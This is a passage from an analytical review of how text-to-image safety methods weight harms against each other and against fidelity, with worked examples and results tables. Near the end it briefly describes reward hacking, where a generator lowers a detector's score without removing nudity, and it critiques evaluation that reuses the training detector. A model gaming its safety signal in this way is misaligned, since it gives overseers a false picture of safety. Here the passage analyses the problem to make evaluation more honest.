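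Han and Lee also use s and the 0.5 threshold to measure their main results, so a different λ would change both which images the policy learns to avoid and which count as failures. Their separate test with Q16 gives some reassurance about the totals, since Q16 flagged 43% of the unmodified generator's images on ordinary test prompts and the weighted score flagged 41%. But the two could flag different images and still reach similar totals, for example if one flagged a statue and the other flagged a battlefield instead.

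Developers can avoid a weighted sum by counting an image as harmful if either detector flags it, as the inappropriate rate does. A low score from one detector then can't cancel a high score from the other. This rule would flag both the statue and the battlefield, so it increases over-suppression. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless images and their errors are independent, the rule wrongly flags 9.75% of them. Developers still have to choose a threshold for each detector.

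### Anchor phrases as hidden weights

In SafeDiffusion-R1, the anchor phrases determine how much each harm counts, with no explicit weight for nudity relative to gore. Kumar and colleagues also trained a version with only unsafe anchors, apparently replacing the safe phrases with a full stop as a nearly empty prompt. The table compares both versions on I2P.

| Measure | Unmodified | Safe and unsafe anchors | Unsafe anchors only |
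|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Detections other than feet, bellies and armpits | 304 | 4 | 3 |
| Flagged by Q16, overall | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| Hate | 44.2% | 16.02% | 30.74% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.12% | 39.56% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 17.33% | 32.01% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 15.86% | 36.83% |
| Sexual content | 60.2% | 11.60% | 27.18% |
| Shocking images | 59.5% | 14.60% | 26.17% |
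| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.00% | 40.44% |

The paper's abstract reports 15 detections and an inappropriate rate of 18.07%, but no single version achieved both. The 15 detections come from the version with only unsafe anchors, and the 18.07% rate comes from the version with both kinds of anchors.

A developer who judged the versions by total NudeNet count would choose unsafe anchors only, while one who used Q16 would choose both kinds. The case for unsafe anchors only is weak because almost all of their advantage comes from feet, bellies and armpits, and without these the counts are 3 and 4. Q16 shows a large difference in every category. For harassment and illegal activity, the version with unsafe anchors only did slightly worse than the unmodified generator.

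Kumar and colleagues conclude that an overly restrictive reward generalises poorly to other harms. Another possible explanation is the wording of the anchors. All three unsafe phrases concern sex, while violence, gore and weapons appear only in the safe phrases. Without the safe phrases, little in the reward discourages violence. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate for sexual content also rose, from 11.60% to 27.18%. Training further versions that each leave out one safe phrase would help distinguish between the two explanations.

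The number of phrases matters as well as their content. With five safe phrases, "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons" supplies a fifth of the safe average. Adding ten phrases about landscapes would reduce its share to a fifteenth. Kumar and colleagues' longer safe list includes "a delicious food photograph", "a cute animal photo" and "a cheerful, friendly photo". With such a list, a grim news photograph could receive a low reward because it isn't cheerful.

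Even the short list combines different standards. One anchor phrase refers to the PG rating, which in the American film system allows some violence and brief nudity, while another excludes all nudity and weapons. "No weapons" could count against an image of a sword in a museum as well as one of a battlefield. None of the short phrases mentions hate, self-harm or drugs.

The paper's equation also uses the anchors to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. A gory prompt with no sexual content might have an average similarity of 0.20 to the safe phrases, which mention gore and weapons, and 0.16 to the unsafe ones. The equation would then classify the prompt as safe and reward the generator for drawing the gore. This probably mattered little in the main experiments, where the prompts concerned either nudity or harmless objects, but it could matter a great deal with a wider set of prompts.

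### When guidance against one harm weakens another

Safe Latent Diffusion combines its harms in a single phrase of 20 items. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *When Safety Collides* that adding items to cover more harms can weaken protection against the harm actually present. They ran Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with different parts of the list, using 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a test set for video generators. They evaluated the images from sexual prompts with NudeNet and those from violent prompts with Q16.

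| Harms in the phrase | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Guidance against sexual content alone removed almost all the nudity that NudeNet could detect. Guidance against every category left about 15 times as much. The gap was smaller for violence, at 6.2% with guidance against violence alone and 13.6% with guidance against every category. Guidance against hate alone made nudity slightly more common than with no guidance at all.

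Xiang and colleagues call this a harmful conflict and trace it to the directions the guidance pushes in. Each category has its own harm direction, ε_harm − ε_without. Suppose the harm direction is (1, 0) for sexual content and (−0.6, 0.8) for hate. Moving away from hate then means moving partly towards sexual content. The average of the two directions is (0.2, 0.4), so pushing away from the average is only a fifth as strong against sexual content as pushing away from sexual content alone.

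To measure the effect in real images, the researchers calculated how much of each category's direction remains in the combined direction. Their formula reduces to the cosine similarity between the two, which is about 0.45 for sexual content in this example. On sexual prompts, they found that the combined direction kept notably little of the sexual direction and that the proportions changed from step to step.

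The averaging example is a simplification. Safe Latent Diffusion sends the whole list through the text encoder as one phrase instead of averaging separate directions, and the encoder may combine the items in other ways. Cancellation between directions is only a plausible explanation for the measured drop in protection.

Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with other word lists, with SAFREE and with a newer generator. The table shows the share of harmful images on sexual prompts.

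| Set-up | No guidance | Hate only | Sexual content only | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 20 keywords | 67.2% | 72.4% | 3.2% | 48.8% |
| Seven category names | 67.2% | 72.7% | 12.2% | 42.9% |
| 42 detailed keywords | 67.2% | 67.4% | 2.8% | 25.8% |
| SAFREE | 67.2% | 72.6% | 32.6% | 63.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 7.8% | 18.2% |

The weakening appears in every row. The claim that guidance against hate increases nudity is less certain, because the increase almost disappears with the detailed keywords and the nudity rate falls slightly on Stable Diffusion 3.

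The two alternative word lists also show that the weights are hard to see in a written description, because developers can't work out how strongly a list acts against a harm by counting its words. Sexual content makes up one of the seven category names in the short list and six of the 42 detailed keywords in the long list, a seventh of each. Yet the full short list left 42.9% of images harmful, and the full long list left 25.8%.

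### Choosing one harm at each step

Xiang and colleagues propose a remedy called Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG). At each denoising step, it selects the category whose harm direction has the highest cosine similarity to the prompt direction, ε_with − ε_without. Safe Latent Diffusion then runs as usual, but with only that category's keywords. If the cosines are 0.62 for sexual content, 0.41 for violence and 0.30 for hate, that step steers away from sexual content only. In effect, CASG gives one category a weight of 1 and the others 0, and the selected category can change at the next step.

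A similar version works with SAFREE. For each category, it measures how much of the prompt's embedding would remain if SAFREE removed the part that matches that category's words. The category that leaves the least is the closest match, and SAFREE removes only the part that matches that category.

On 3,443 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, adding CASG to Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the share of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8%. On I2P, the share fell from 12.7% to 10.2%, with relative reductions ranging from 61.2% for sexual content to 1.0% for harassment. FID and caption match on harmless captions hardly changed. Adding CASG to SAFREE lowered the share of harmful images on T2VSafetyBench only from 41.5% to 37.5%.

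Choosing a category from the prompt before generation is simpler but worked less reliably. When GPT-4o chose the category, 12.3% of images on T2VSafetyBench were harmful, slightly more than with CASG. On Unsafe Diffusion, a set of prompts written by users, the share was 20.1%, worse than both CASG (9.8%) and ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion (15.7%). Xiang and colleagues suggest that language models misclassify ambiguous prompts and that a fixed choice can't adapt to changes during denoising.

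CASG needs a separate noise prediction for each category, so using seven categories raised the time per image from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds. It may also work poorly on an image that is both sexual and violent. If the cosines are 0.50 and 0.49, the harm with the 0.50 gets the whole correction at that step. People still have to decide which categories exist and what belongs in each.

### What a caption-based safety score measures

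A weight has its intended effect only if the signal it multiplies measures the intended harm. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, tested this for a safety score based on CLIP. They studied simulated vehicles, not image generators, but their score is similar to the anchor phrases in SafeDiffusion-R1. The score equals the average similarity between a camera image and four safe captions minus the average similarity between the image and four danger captions. One safe caption describes a racecar "centered on the track and driving safely", and one danger caption describes a racecar about to crash.

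At first the score seemed to work. In a racing simulation, it began to fall about 20 steps before the car hit something. To find out why, Tetteh and Fleming kept the recorded images fixed and changed the captions.

When the researchers negated the four safe captions, similarity to those captions still fell before contact by almost the same amount, 0.507 standard deviations instead of 0.527. With captions about unrelated scenes, the change reversed direction. A score based only on what all eight captions had in common, without contrasting safe and dangerous, kept 73% of the original effect. The fall was also larger when obstacles were far away than near, although the researchers didn't formally test that difference.

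They conclude that the score mainly measured how closely the image resembled a racecar on a track. A car leaving its course looks less like that scene and is also more likely to hit something, so the score can help predict a collision without detecting the obstacle.

In a separate driving simulation, Tetteh and Fleming used a confidence value derived from the score to scale a reward bonus. The catastrophe rate was 0.281 without the bonus, 0.192 with the confidence value and 0.176 with a constant in its place. The difference between the last two could easily be chance, so the improvement over no bonus isn't evidence that the visual information helped.

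These findings don't show that SafeDiffusion-R1 fails to recognise nudity. Its unsafe phrases describe pornography and its safe phrases mostly don't, so the two groups may be easier to separate than captions that all describe a racecar. Nudity, as measured by NudeNet, also fell sharply. The doubts are greater for gore and weapons, because the safe phrases mention them only in negated form, and CLIP may largely ignore negation.

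Rescaling can increase the effect of an unclear contrast between safe and danger embeddings. In Tetteh and Fleming's smaller CLIP model, the average safe and danger embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.962. If both averages have length 1, their difference has length √(2 − 2 × 0.962) ≈ 0.28. SafeDiffusion-R1 rescales its safety direction to length 1, which would make such a difference about 3.6 times as long, including any part that comes from incidental wording.

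Kumar and colleagues do test their direction with reworded prompts, including synonyms and negations. As the steering strength α grows, the safety scores of safe and unsafe prompts rise steadily, which they present as evidence that steering works. But this result follows from the formula. If a prompt's score is c before steering, its score afterwards is

(c + α) / √(1 + 2αc + α²)

This increases with α for any direction, even a random one, unless the prompt already points in exactly the same or the opposite direction. A more informative test would be to retrain the generator with negated or unrelated anchor phrases, as Tetteh and Fleming did.

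### Who should set the weights

People disagree about whether the statue or the battlefield should count as harmful, so better measurement wouldn't settle the question. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) studied this kind of disagreement with a dataset called DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), in which a demographically varied pool of people judged the safety of images for 1,000 prompts. Demographic groups perceived harm differently, and the differences depended on the context.

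Averaging the raters still involves a choice of weights, because the mix of raters sets them. Suppose 60% of one group and 10% of another consider the statue harmful. If each group supplies half of the raters, 35% of all raters consider it harmful, and a majority rule allows the statue. If the first group supplies 90% of the raters, the figure is 55%, and the same rule forbids it, even though opinions within each group haven't changed. Any detector trained on average ratings, including Q16, inherits weights of this kind from its raters.

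*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes using one generator to suppress different content for different users. Along with the prompt, the generator receives a user profile covering factors such as age, mental health and personal beliefs. Cross-attention layers bring the profile into the denoising process.

The case for having several cutoffs for what counts as harmful is strongest when the harm is the viewer's own distress. Someone recovering from self-harm may want to avoid images that a medical illustrator needs. A single cutoff would show the first person too much or the second too little, and one set at even a perfectly measured average across viewers would do both.

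A single rule for all users is easier to test, explain and enforce than rules based on user profiles. A developer can publish one rule and measure how often the generator breaks it, whereas thousands of profiles would require far more testing. Profiles also contain sensitive information, and users could lie about their age or beliefs to get fewer restrictions. A person's demographic group also only imperfectly predicts what they find harmful.

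The most important argument for setting the same limit for all users is that images affect other people too. A sexual image made to humiliate a real person harms that person, however tolerant the user is. Images also spread, so someone with a strict profile may see a picture that someone with a permissive profile made.

These arguments support a mixed arrangement, with the same limits for everyone on harm to other people and adjustable weights for what users are willing to see themselves. An adult could choose whether to allow the statue and the battlefield, but no user could permit sexual images of a real person without that person's consent. Some methods are easier to adjust in this way than others. Users of Safe Latent Diffusion can edit the harm phrase before generating each image, and a developer could let them switch CASG's categories on and off while keeping some compulsory. Changing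 λ in Han and Lee's policy would require retraining the probe and the policy, and changing SafeDiffusion-R1's anchors would require retraining the generator.

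## How weights between safety and fidelity decide how much harm is tolerated

The weights inside a harm score determine which images count as harmful. Methods that suppress more harm usually also change harmless images more, so a second set of weights determines how much harm a developer accepts to preserve fidelity.

### Weights as a rate of exchange

Suppose an objective adds up two scores, each between 0 and 1:

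R = w_safe × safety + w_prompt × prompt-following

For one prompt, the generator draws two images. Image X scores 0.95 for safety and 0.40 for prompt-following, and image Y scores 0.60 and 0.90. X might show a clothed figure in the wrong setting, and Y the requested scene with some nudity. X leads by 0.35 on safety and trails by 0.50 on prompt-following, so it has the higher weighted total only if the safety weight is more than 0.50 / 0.35 ≈ 1.43 times the prompt-following weight. With both weights set to 1, Y totals 1.50 and X totals 1.35. If the developer doubles the safety weight, X totals 2.30 and Y totals 2.10.

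The ratio of the safety weight to the fidelity weight sets how much better an image must follow the prompt to make up for being less safe. At a ratio of 2, a 0.1 change in safety counts as much as a 0.2 change in prompt-following. A 0.1 loss in safety therefore still raises the total score if prompt-following improves by more than 0.2, and a low safety score alone never rules an image out.

The ratio also depends on how the scores are scaled. If a different detector compressed the same images' scores into the range from 0.9 to 1, a safety weight of 2 would have only a tenth of its original effect.

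### Pareto fronts and what a weighted sum can miss

An option is on the Pareto front if no alternative is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. X and Y are both on the front, because X is safer and Y follows the prompt better. The weights determine which one is chosen.

Another image, Z, scores 0.75 for safety and 0.60 for prompt-following. It is safer than Y and follows the prompt better than X, so it is also on the front, but no pair of weights selects it. At the ratio of 1.43, X and Y tie at 1.76 while Z has 1.67. X has the highest total at higher ratios, and Y has the highest at lower ones. On a graph of the two scores, Z lies below the straight line from X to Y, where a weighted sum can't select it. If Z scored 0.75 on both measures, it would lie above the line and have the highest total at any ratio between 1 and 1.75.

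A minimum safety score can make Z the choice in either case. If the rule is to choose the image that best follows the prompt among those with a safety score of at least 0.70, Y is excluded and Z beats X because it follows the prompt better.

The dent matters less if only averages count. A generator that produced X 43% of the time and Y 57% of the time would match Z's average safety of 0.75 and follow prompts better on average, scoring 0.69 to Z's 0.60. But more than half of its images would have Y's safety score of 0.60, so a developer who cares about the least safe images would still prefer Z.

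### ForceForget's two sets of weights

*ForceForget*, which Han and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses one pair of weights within its safety reward and another to balance safety against fidelity. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the reinforcement-learning method DDPO. Each round uses 32 images generated from four one-word prompts: "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic".

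A publicly available classifier scores each finished image. Han and Li use its scores for the classes "Neutral" and "Porn", with a positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second:

r_safe = 1 × Neutral − 2 × Porn

With weights of 1 for Neutral and −2 for Porn, an image with a Neutral score of 0.7 and a Porn score of 0.2 has a combined score of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With weights of 1 and −1, its combined score would be 0.5.

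These weights matter mainly for images that fit neither class. If Neutral and Porn were the only classes and always added up to 1, rescaling the reward to run from 0 to 1 would give 1 − Porn whatever the weights. But if the classifier has other classes, an image can score close to 0 on both Neutral and Porn. Its rescaled reward is then about 0.67 with Neutral and Porn weights of 1 and −2, 0.50 with 1 and −1, and 0.33 with 2 and −1. Penalising pornography more heavily therefore raises the relative reward for ambiguous images. Han and Li rescale the safety reward to this range, though they don't give the formula.

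The second reward is meant to preserve harmless content. BLIP, a captioning model, describes the generated image, and a filter deletes words such as "nude" and "breast". For example, "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair". The reward adds two CLIP scores:

r_align = CLIP(image, filtered caption) + CLIP(image, "a photo of person wearing cloth")

Although Han and Li call this an alignment reward, it never compares the image with the user's prompt. The first score measures how well the image fits a cleaned-up description of itself. The second directly rewards clothing, so it is also a safety signal. The combined reward is

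r = λ₁ × r_safe + λ₂ × r_align

Han and Li set both λs to 1 after rescaling the two rewards to the same range.

Reinforcement learning alone removed nudity slowly, so they added a small trainable layer in cross-attention, which they call a Safe Adapter. CLIP's text encoder turns every prompt into 77 embeddings, padding short prompts to fit. The adapter processes only the last four embeddings, while LoRA layers handle the other 73. In a short prompt, the last four are padding, so the adapter can change the picture without overwriting the words that describe it.

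On the I2P prompts, NudeNet's detections fell from 810 to 38. On harmless COCO captions, FID rose from 19.59 to 26.73 and the caption match fell from 31.33 to 30.53. The trained generator could still draw recognisable celebrities, with a face detector identifying 90.7% of them. When a user supplied a nude picture as the starting point and asked for "a photo of a naked person", 96.4% of the method's results contained no nudity, compared with less than 30% for each of the five other methods.

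### What happened when the weights changed

Han and Li trained a separate generator for 60 epochs at each of several weight settings. The table gives the share of images generated from I2P's 931 sexual prompts in which NudeNet detected no exposed breasts, buttocks, genitals or anus. Caption match was measured on 3,000 harmless captions.

| Neutral and Porn weights | λ₁ (safety) and λ₂ (alignment) | Images without nudity | Caption match |
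|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 82.92% | 30.985 |
| 1, −2 | 1, 1 | 97.96% | 30.786 |
| 2, −1 | 1, 1 | 90.98% | 30.864 |
| 1, −2 | 1, 2 | 91.41% | 30.900 |
| 1, −2 | 2, 1 | 81.95% | 30.997 |

Han and Li call the first measure the nudity removal rate, but unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.5 already scores 78.3% on it. The weakest setting in the table therefore achieved very little.

That setting is the one with double weight on safety. Doubling λ₁ should have made the generator safer, but the share of images without nudity fell from 97.96% to 81.95%. Han and Li conclude that balanced weights erase nudity better. Their runs with only one of the two rewards make this hard to accept:

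| Epoch | Safety reward only: no nudity | Caption match | Alignment reward only: no nudity | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.76% | 31.05 | 91.94% | 31.15 |
| 20 | 90.12% | 30.64 | 92.48% | 31.05 |
| 30 | 95.70% | 30.26 | 93.56% | 31.02 |
| 40 | 96.24% | 21.16 | 93.45% | 30.94 |
| 50 | 96.13% | 29.84 | 93.89% | 31.01 |

Weighting safety over fidelity by 2 to 1 left 82% of images free of nudity, compared with 98% for equal weights and 96% for training on the safety reward alone. Because the 2 to 1 ratio lies between the other two settings, its lower result is more likely to come from variation between training runs than from the weights. Changing the number of embeddings that the adapter processes produced similar jumps, with 83.67% of images free of nudity for 8 embeddings, 96.78% for 16 and 83.35% for 32. Several runs per setting would show how much of this variation is chance.

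Across the five weight settings, the generators that produced less nudity also tended to match captions less well. This trade-off is expected, but the distance each run happened to move from the original generator may explain it better than the weights do.

The single-reward runs are more informative about fidelity. With the safety reward alone, caption match fell from 31.05 to 29.84 between epochs 10 and 50, while with the alignment reward alone it barely changed. (The 21.16 at epoch 40 is probably a misprint, since the scores before and after it are about 30.) Han and Li say a generator trained only on the alignment reward struggles to erase nudity, but it reached almost 94%, well above the 78.3% for unmodified v1.5, presumably because half of that reward is for showing a clothed person. The two λs therefore don't cleanly separate safety from fidelity.

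Han and Li also acknowledge that training with the same fixed weights for every prompt may suppress too much in mildly unsafe cases and penalise very unsafe ones too little.

### ShieldCLIP's five weights

*ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) reports a weight sweep with clearer results. Its predecessor, Safe-CLIP, treated every machine-made "unsafe" example as unsafe, even though a caption about fraud can produce a picture of an ordinary office. In the new dataset of 195,000 quadruplets, automatic classifiers label each generated caption and image separately. Both are unsafe in only 52.3% of the generated pairs. Only the caption is unsafe in 30.5%, only the image in 8.4%, and neither in 8.8%.

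The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

L = λ_real × L_real + λ_safe × L_safe + λ_redir × L_redir + λ_mix × L_mix + λ_coh × L_coh

The first two terms keep real examples and harmless generated ones close to their original CLIP embeddings. L_redir moves unsafe items towards their safe counterparts. When only one half of a pair is unsafe, L_mix moves only that half. L_coh keeps the caption and image matched when both are unsafe.

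Poppi and colleagues tried five weight settings with Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table gives the share of images generated from their dataset's unsafe captions that NudeNet or Q16 flagged, along with FID and the average CLIP similarity on 30,000 COCO samples. It lists the weights in the same order as the formula.

| Setting | Harmful images | FID | CLIP similarity | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
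| Unmodified | 25.4% | 14.7 | 0.266 | – |
| High preservation | 3.3% | 15.1 | 0.258 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Medium preservation | 2.4% | 15.5 | 0.255 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1, 0.25 |
| Chosen setting | 1.0% | 17.8 | 0.255 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Medium redirection | 0.8% | 18.1 | 0.244 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.1 |
| High redirection | 0.7% | 19.6 | 0.241 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 |

Most of the reduction in harm comes with little loss of image fidelity. The high-preservation setting lowers the share of harmful images by 22.1 percentage points and raises FID by only 0.4. The chosen setting removes another 2.3 points but adds 2.7 to FID, and high redirection removes just 0.3 points more while adding a further 1.8. Poppi and colleagues describe their choice as a balanced operating point, and the small benefit of further redirection supports stopping there. The case for going that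 far is less obvious, because a developer who valued image quality more could reasonably choose medium preservation and accept 24 harmful images per thousand instead of 10.

The sweep can't isolate the effect of each weight because it changes several at once. For example, between the chosen setting and the medium-redirection setting, λ_redir rises from 0.1 to 0.25 while λ_coh falls from 0.25 to 0.1.

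Better training data or a better loss can improve safety without reducing fidelity as much. On the same captions, Safe-CLIP left 6.1% of images harmful, with an FID of 15.7 and a CLIP similarity of 0.259. ShieldCLIP's high-preservation setting produces about half as many harmful images, with a slightly better FID and almost the same similarity. Reweighting can't fix a badly designed loss, either. When Poppi and colleagues used plain cosine similarity instead of the contrastive terms, which compare matching pairs with mismatched ones, 2.8% of images were harmful but FID reached 80.3. The medium-preservation setting has both less harm and a better FID, so the cosine-only version isn't on the Pareto front.

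### β as a price on changing the generator

In the DPO loss for pairs of safe and unsafe images, β sets the penalty for departing from the original generator. This affects fidelity indirectly. A generator that has barely changed still responds to harmless prompts as before, but it also keeps most of its harmful behaviour.

Patel and colleagues varied β on the fast generator SD-Turbo. They counted NudeNet detections over six sets of unsafe prompts and used LPIPS to measure how much images for harmless prompts had changed. LPIPS compares the responses of an image-recognition network to two pictures, and is 0 when the pictures are identical. These are the results for ordinary DPO, one of their baselines:

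| β | NudeNet detections | Image change (LPIPS) | Detections removed per 0.01 of extra change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 876 | 0 | – |
| 1,000 | 817 | 0.0025 | 236 |
| 500 | 716 | 0.0090 | 155 |
| 250 | 455 | 0.0337 | 106 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.1565 | 32 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, compares each row with the one above it. The amount of image change per detection removed rises steadily. Lowering β from 250 to 100 removes most of the remaining nudity, but changes the images more than three times as much per detection removed as the previous step did. At β = 1,000, the harmless images barely change, but almost all the nudity remains.

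The sweep doesn't isolate the effect of β, because Patel and colleagues divided the learning rate by the same factor whenever they raised β. They reason that β scales the learning rate at the start of training. That holds for the simplest training algorithms, but they used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. A tenfold larger gradient therefore hardly changes the size of the step, so dividing the learning rate by ten makes the step about ten times smaller. All the runs lasted 500 iterations, so those with high β may have removed little nudity mainly because their steps were so small. Repeating the sweep with a fixed learning rate would separate the two effects.

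The amount of harm that a given β leaves also varies between generators and types of content. At β = 250, ordinary DPO left 52% of the original nudity detections on SD-Turbo, 71% on DreamShaper V8 and 75% on DreamShaper V7. On DreamShaper V8, the same setting removed Angelina Jolie's face completely, according to a celebrity detector, but less than a third of the nudity detections. It also badly damaged other faces, with recognition of four other celebrities falling from 68% to 9%. At β = 500, recognition of those four recovered to 60%, but the detector still recognised Jolie in 27% of her images. A developer who copies β from a paper therefore can't assume that the level of harm will match what the paper reports.

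Patel and colleagues' own loss gives a better choice of trade-offs on SD-Turbo:

| β | NudeNet detections | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 0.198 |
| 250 | 5 | 0.135 |
| 500 | 6 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 0.040 |

Setting β to 100 produces more detections and more image change than setting it to 250, so β = 100 is not on the Pareto front, although the paper plots it on what it calls a Pareto curve. Raising β from 250 to 500 is attractive because it reduces image change by 41% and adds only one detection.

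This loss also includes a fidelity term, with its own weight λ, that keeps the trained copy's predictions for safe images close to the frozen copy's. Raising λ preserves harmless images better but removes less of the target. Patel and colleagues found that a λ of 100 worked well for removing a celebrity and 10 for removing nudity, so a good value for this weight also depends on the task.

### Stating a limit instead of a weight

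With weights, a developer sets a price and finds out after training how much harm remains. Constrained optimisation reverses this. The developer states the tolerated level of harm, τ, and the algorithm looks for the best fidelity within it:

maximise E[fidelity] subject to E[harm] ≤ τ

A standard way to solve such a problem is to let the safety weight w adjust during training:

w_new = max(0, w_old + k × (E[harm] − τ))

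Here k controls how fast the weight changes. With τ = 0.01, k = 10 and a measured average harm of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4. If harm then falls to 0.005, the weight drops by 0.05. The final weight may be one the developer could have chosen by hand, but the stated tolerance, unlike a fixed β, keeps its meaning when the generator changes.

A limit on average harm can still allow some very harmful images. An average of 0.01 could mean that every image is very slightly suggestive or that one in a hundred is pornographic. Ruling out the second case requires a limit on the harm of each image, or on the share of images whose harm exceeds a threshold.

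SC-DPO, a safety-constrained variant of direct preference optimization, adds a safety cost to the preference objective. This separates safety from general preference, so an attractive image doesn't automatically count as a safe one. But a large enough gain in preference can still outweigh any safety cost with a finite weight.

Prompt projection, a method from February 2026, applies a limit before generation. It moves prompts into a set with a stated tolerance for harm. A simplified version shows how this differs from a fixed shift. Let c be a prompt's embedding and v a direction of length 1 that points towards harm. If the harm score is the dot product c · v, the closest embedding within the tolerance τ is

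c′ = c − max(0, c · v − τ) × v

For a prompt c = (0.6, 0.8), with v = (1, 0) and a limit of τ = 0.1, the harm score is 0.6, and the projection moves the prompt to (0.1, 0.8). A prompt with a score of 0.05 doesn't change. The projection makes a larger correction the further a prompt exceeds the limit, while SafeDiffusion-R1 adds the same α × v to every unsafe prompt before rescaling. Limiting a prompt's harm score doesn't guarantee a safe image, however, because generators can produce nudity from prompts that don't mention it.

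### Why a finite weight can't express a prohibition

Some images are unacceptable however well they follow the prompt. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that EU bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026. A ban on a class of images allows no trade-offs, so better composition or a closer match with the prompt doesn't make a banned image partly acceptable. How much care the law requires of developers is a separate question.

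A weighted objective can't reproduce this exactly. Suppose training maximises a reward r minus w times a harm score h, with the usual penalty β for moving away from the original generator. The solution has the same form as the one behind the DPO loss:

p_θ(x) = p_ref(x) × exp((r(x) − w × h(x)) / β) / Z

The exponential is never zero. If the original generator could produce a prohibited image, the trained one still can, at any finite w.

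For example, suppose 1 in 100 of the original images is prohibited, with h = 1 for those images and 0 for the rest, β = 1 and all rewards equal. With w = 5, about 68 images in a million are still prohibited. If prohibited images also get 2 more points of reward because they fit their prompts better, the number rises to about 500 in a million. Raising w to 10 with equal rewards lowers it to about one in two million, which may be good enough in practice but does not rule out prohibited images. Real training would also not fully reach this ideal solution.

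Weights can enforce a prohibition more easily when they are used to rank finished images. If fidelity runs from 0 to 1 and a perfect detector gives prohibited images a harm score of 1 and all others 0, any safety weight larger than the fidelity weight ranks every permitted image above every prohibited one. With graded harm scores, that may not be enough. If a prohibited image scores only 0.01 higher for harm than a permitted one, the safety weight must exceed 100 times the fidelity weight to guarantee the right order, and smaller gaps need still larger weights. Ranking also selects the least bad image when every candidate is prohibited, whereas a prohibition requires the system to return nothing.

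### A limit still needs a detector and a threshold

A limit still involves some of these choices, because software has to recognise what the limit excludes. Suppose a detector catches 99% of prohibited images and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. If 100 images in a million are prohibited, it catches 99 of them but also blocks about 10,000 permitted ones. Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more prohibited images but also block more permitted ones.

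Choosing that threshold brings back a rate of exchange. Let p be the probability that an image is prohibited, and suppose that missing a prohibited image is R times as bad as blocking a permitted one. Blocking is the better choice when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which means

p > 1 / (1 + R)

The threshold is 0.01 when R = 99 and 0.001 when R = 999. Treating a miss as infinitely bad would lower the threshold to 0, and the system would block every image that had any chance of being prohibited.

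The images in the EU example are especially hard to recognize. NudeNet can detect an exposed body but can't determine whether the face belongs to a real person or whether that person consented. Poppi and colleagues say that ethical and practical constraints prevent researchers from collecting real unsafe content at scale, and this is especially true of images of child abuse.

When the detector correctly identifies a prohibited image, a limit excludes it regardless of its other merits, while a weighted sum still counts good prompt-following in its favour. A developer can use both, with weights for matters of degree such as artistic nudity and a separate check that blocks prohibited images whatever their total score.

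## Whether the reported safety gains can be trusted

Most safety results for these methods are counts of images that a detector flagged. A lower count means the generator is safer only if the harmful content is gone, rather than changed into something the detector misses. The generator must also still be able to produce harmless images, and the improvement must last through further training.

### Is the content gone, or only the detector's signal?

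A detector's score only approximates what people would see in the picture. Training, like guidance, can lower the score without removing the nudity, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

Using the same detector for training and evaluation can overstate the safety gain even if the model doesn't learn to evade the detector. Suppose 50 of every 100 images show nudity and the detector catches 45 of them, with no false alarms. If training removes exactly the images that the detector flags, 55 remain and 5 of them show nudity. The detector now flags 0%, although the true rate is 9%. A second detector that catches 90% of nude images and makes unrelated mistakes would flag about 8%. But if it misses the same kinds of images as the first, such as dimly lit scenes, it would also flag nearly 0%.

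Testing a method with the detector that trained or steered it is circular. Two detectors can also give conflicting results when neither supplied the training signal, as NudeNet and Q16 did on which version of SafeDiffusion-R1 was safer.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, trained with NudeNet but measured their main results with a different detector, Open-NSFW2. They also published human labels and NudeNet's counts, so readers can see how much the results depend on the evaluator.

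Their method, Adaptive Noise Sampling, is an addition to concept-erasure methods such as ESD, which trains the negative prompt's effect into the generator. At each training step, the generator draws 20 images of the unwanted concept from different starting noise. NudeNet gives each image a confidence a_i between 0 and 1, which becomes a weight:

w_i = a_i / (ā + γ)

Here ā is the average confidence of the 20 images, and γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An image with a confidence of 0.8 in a batch that averages 0.2 gets a weight of 4. Only the four images with the largest weights contribute to the update. If NudeNet misses the nudity in an image, the image's weight is close to 0 and it doesn't affect training, so the training has the same blind spots as NudeNet. But NudeNet only selects the examples, and ESD's loss does the erasing, so the generator has less opportunity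 to learn NudeNet's errors than it would if the score were its reward.

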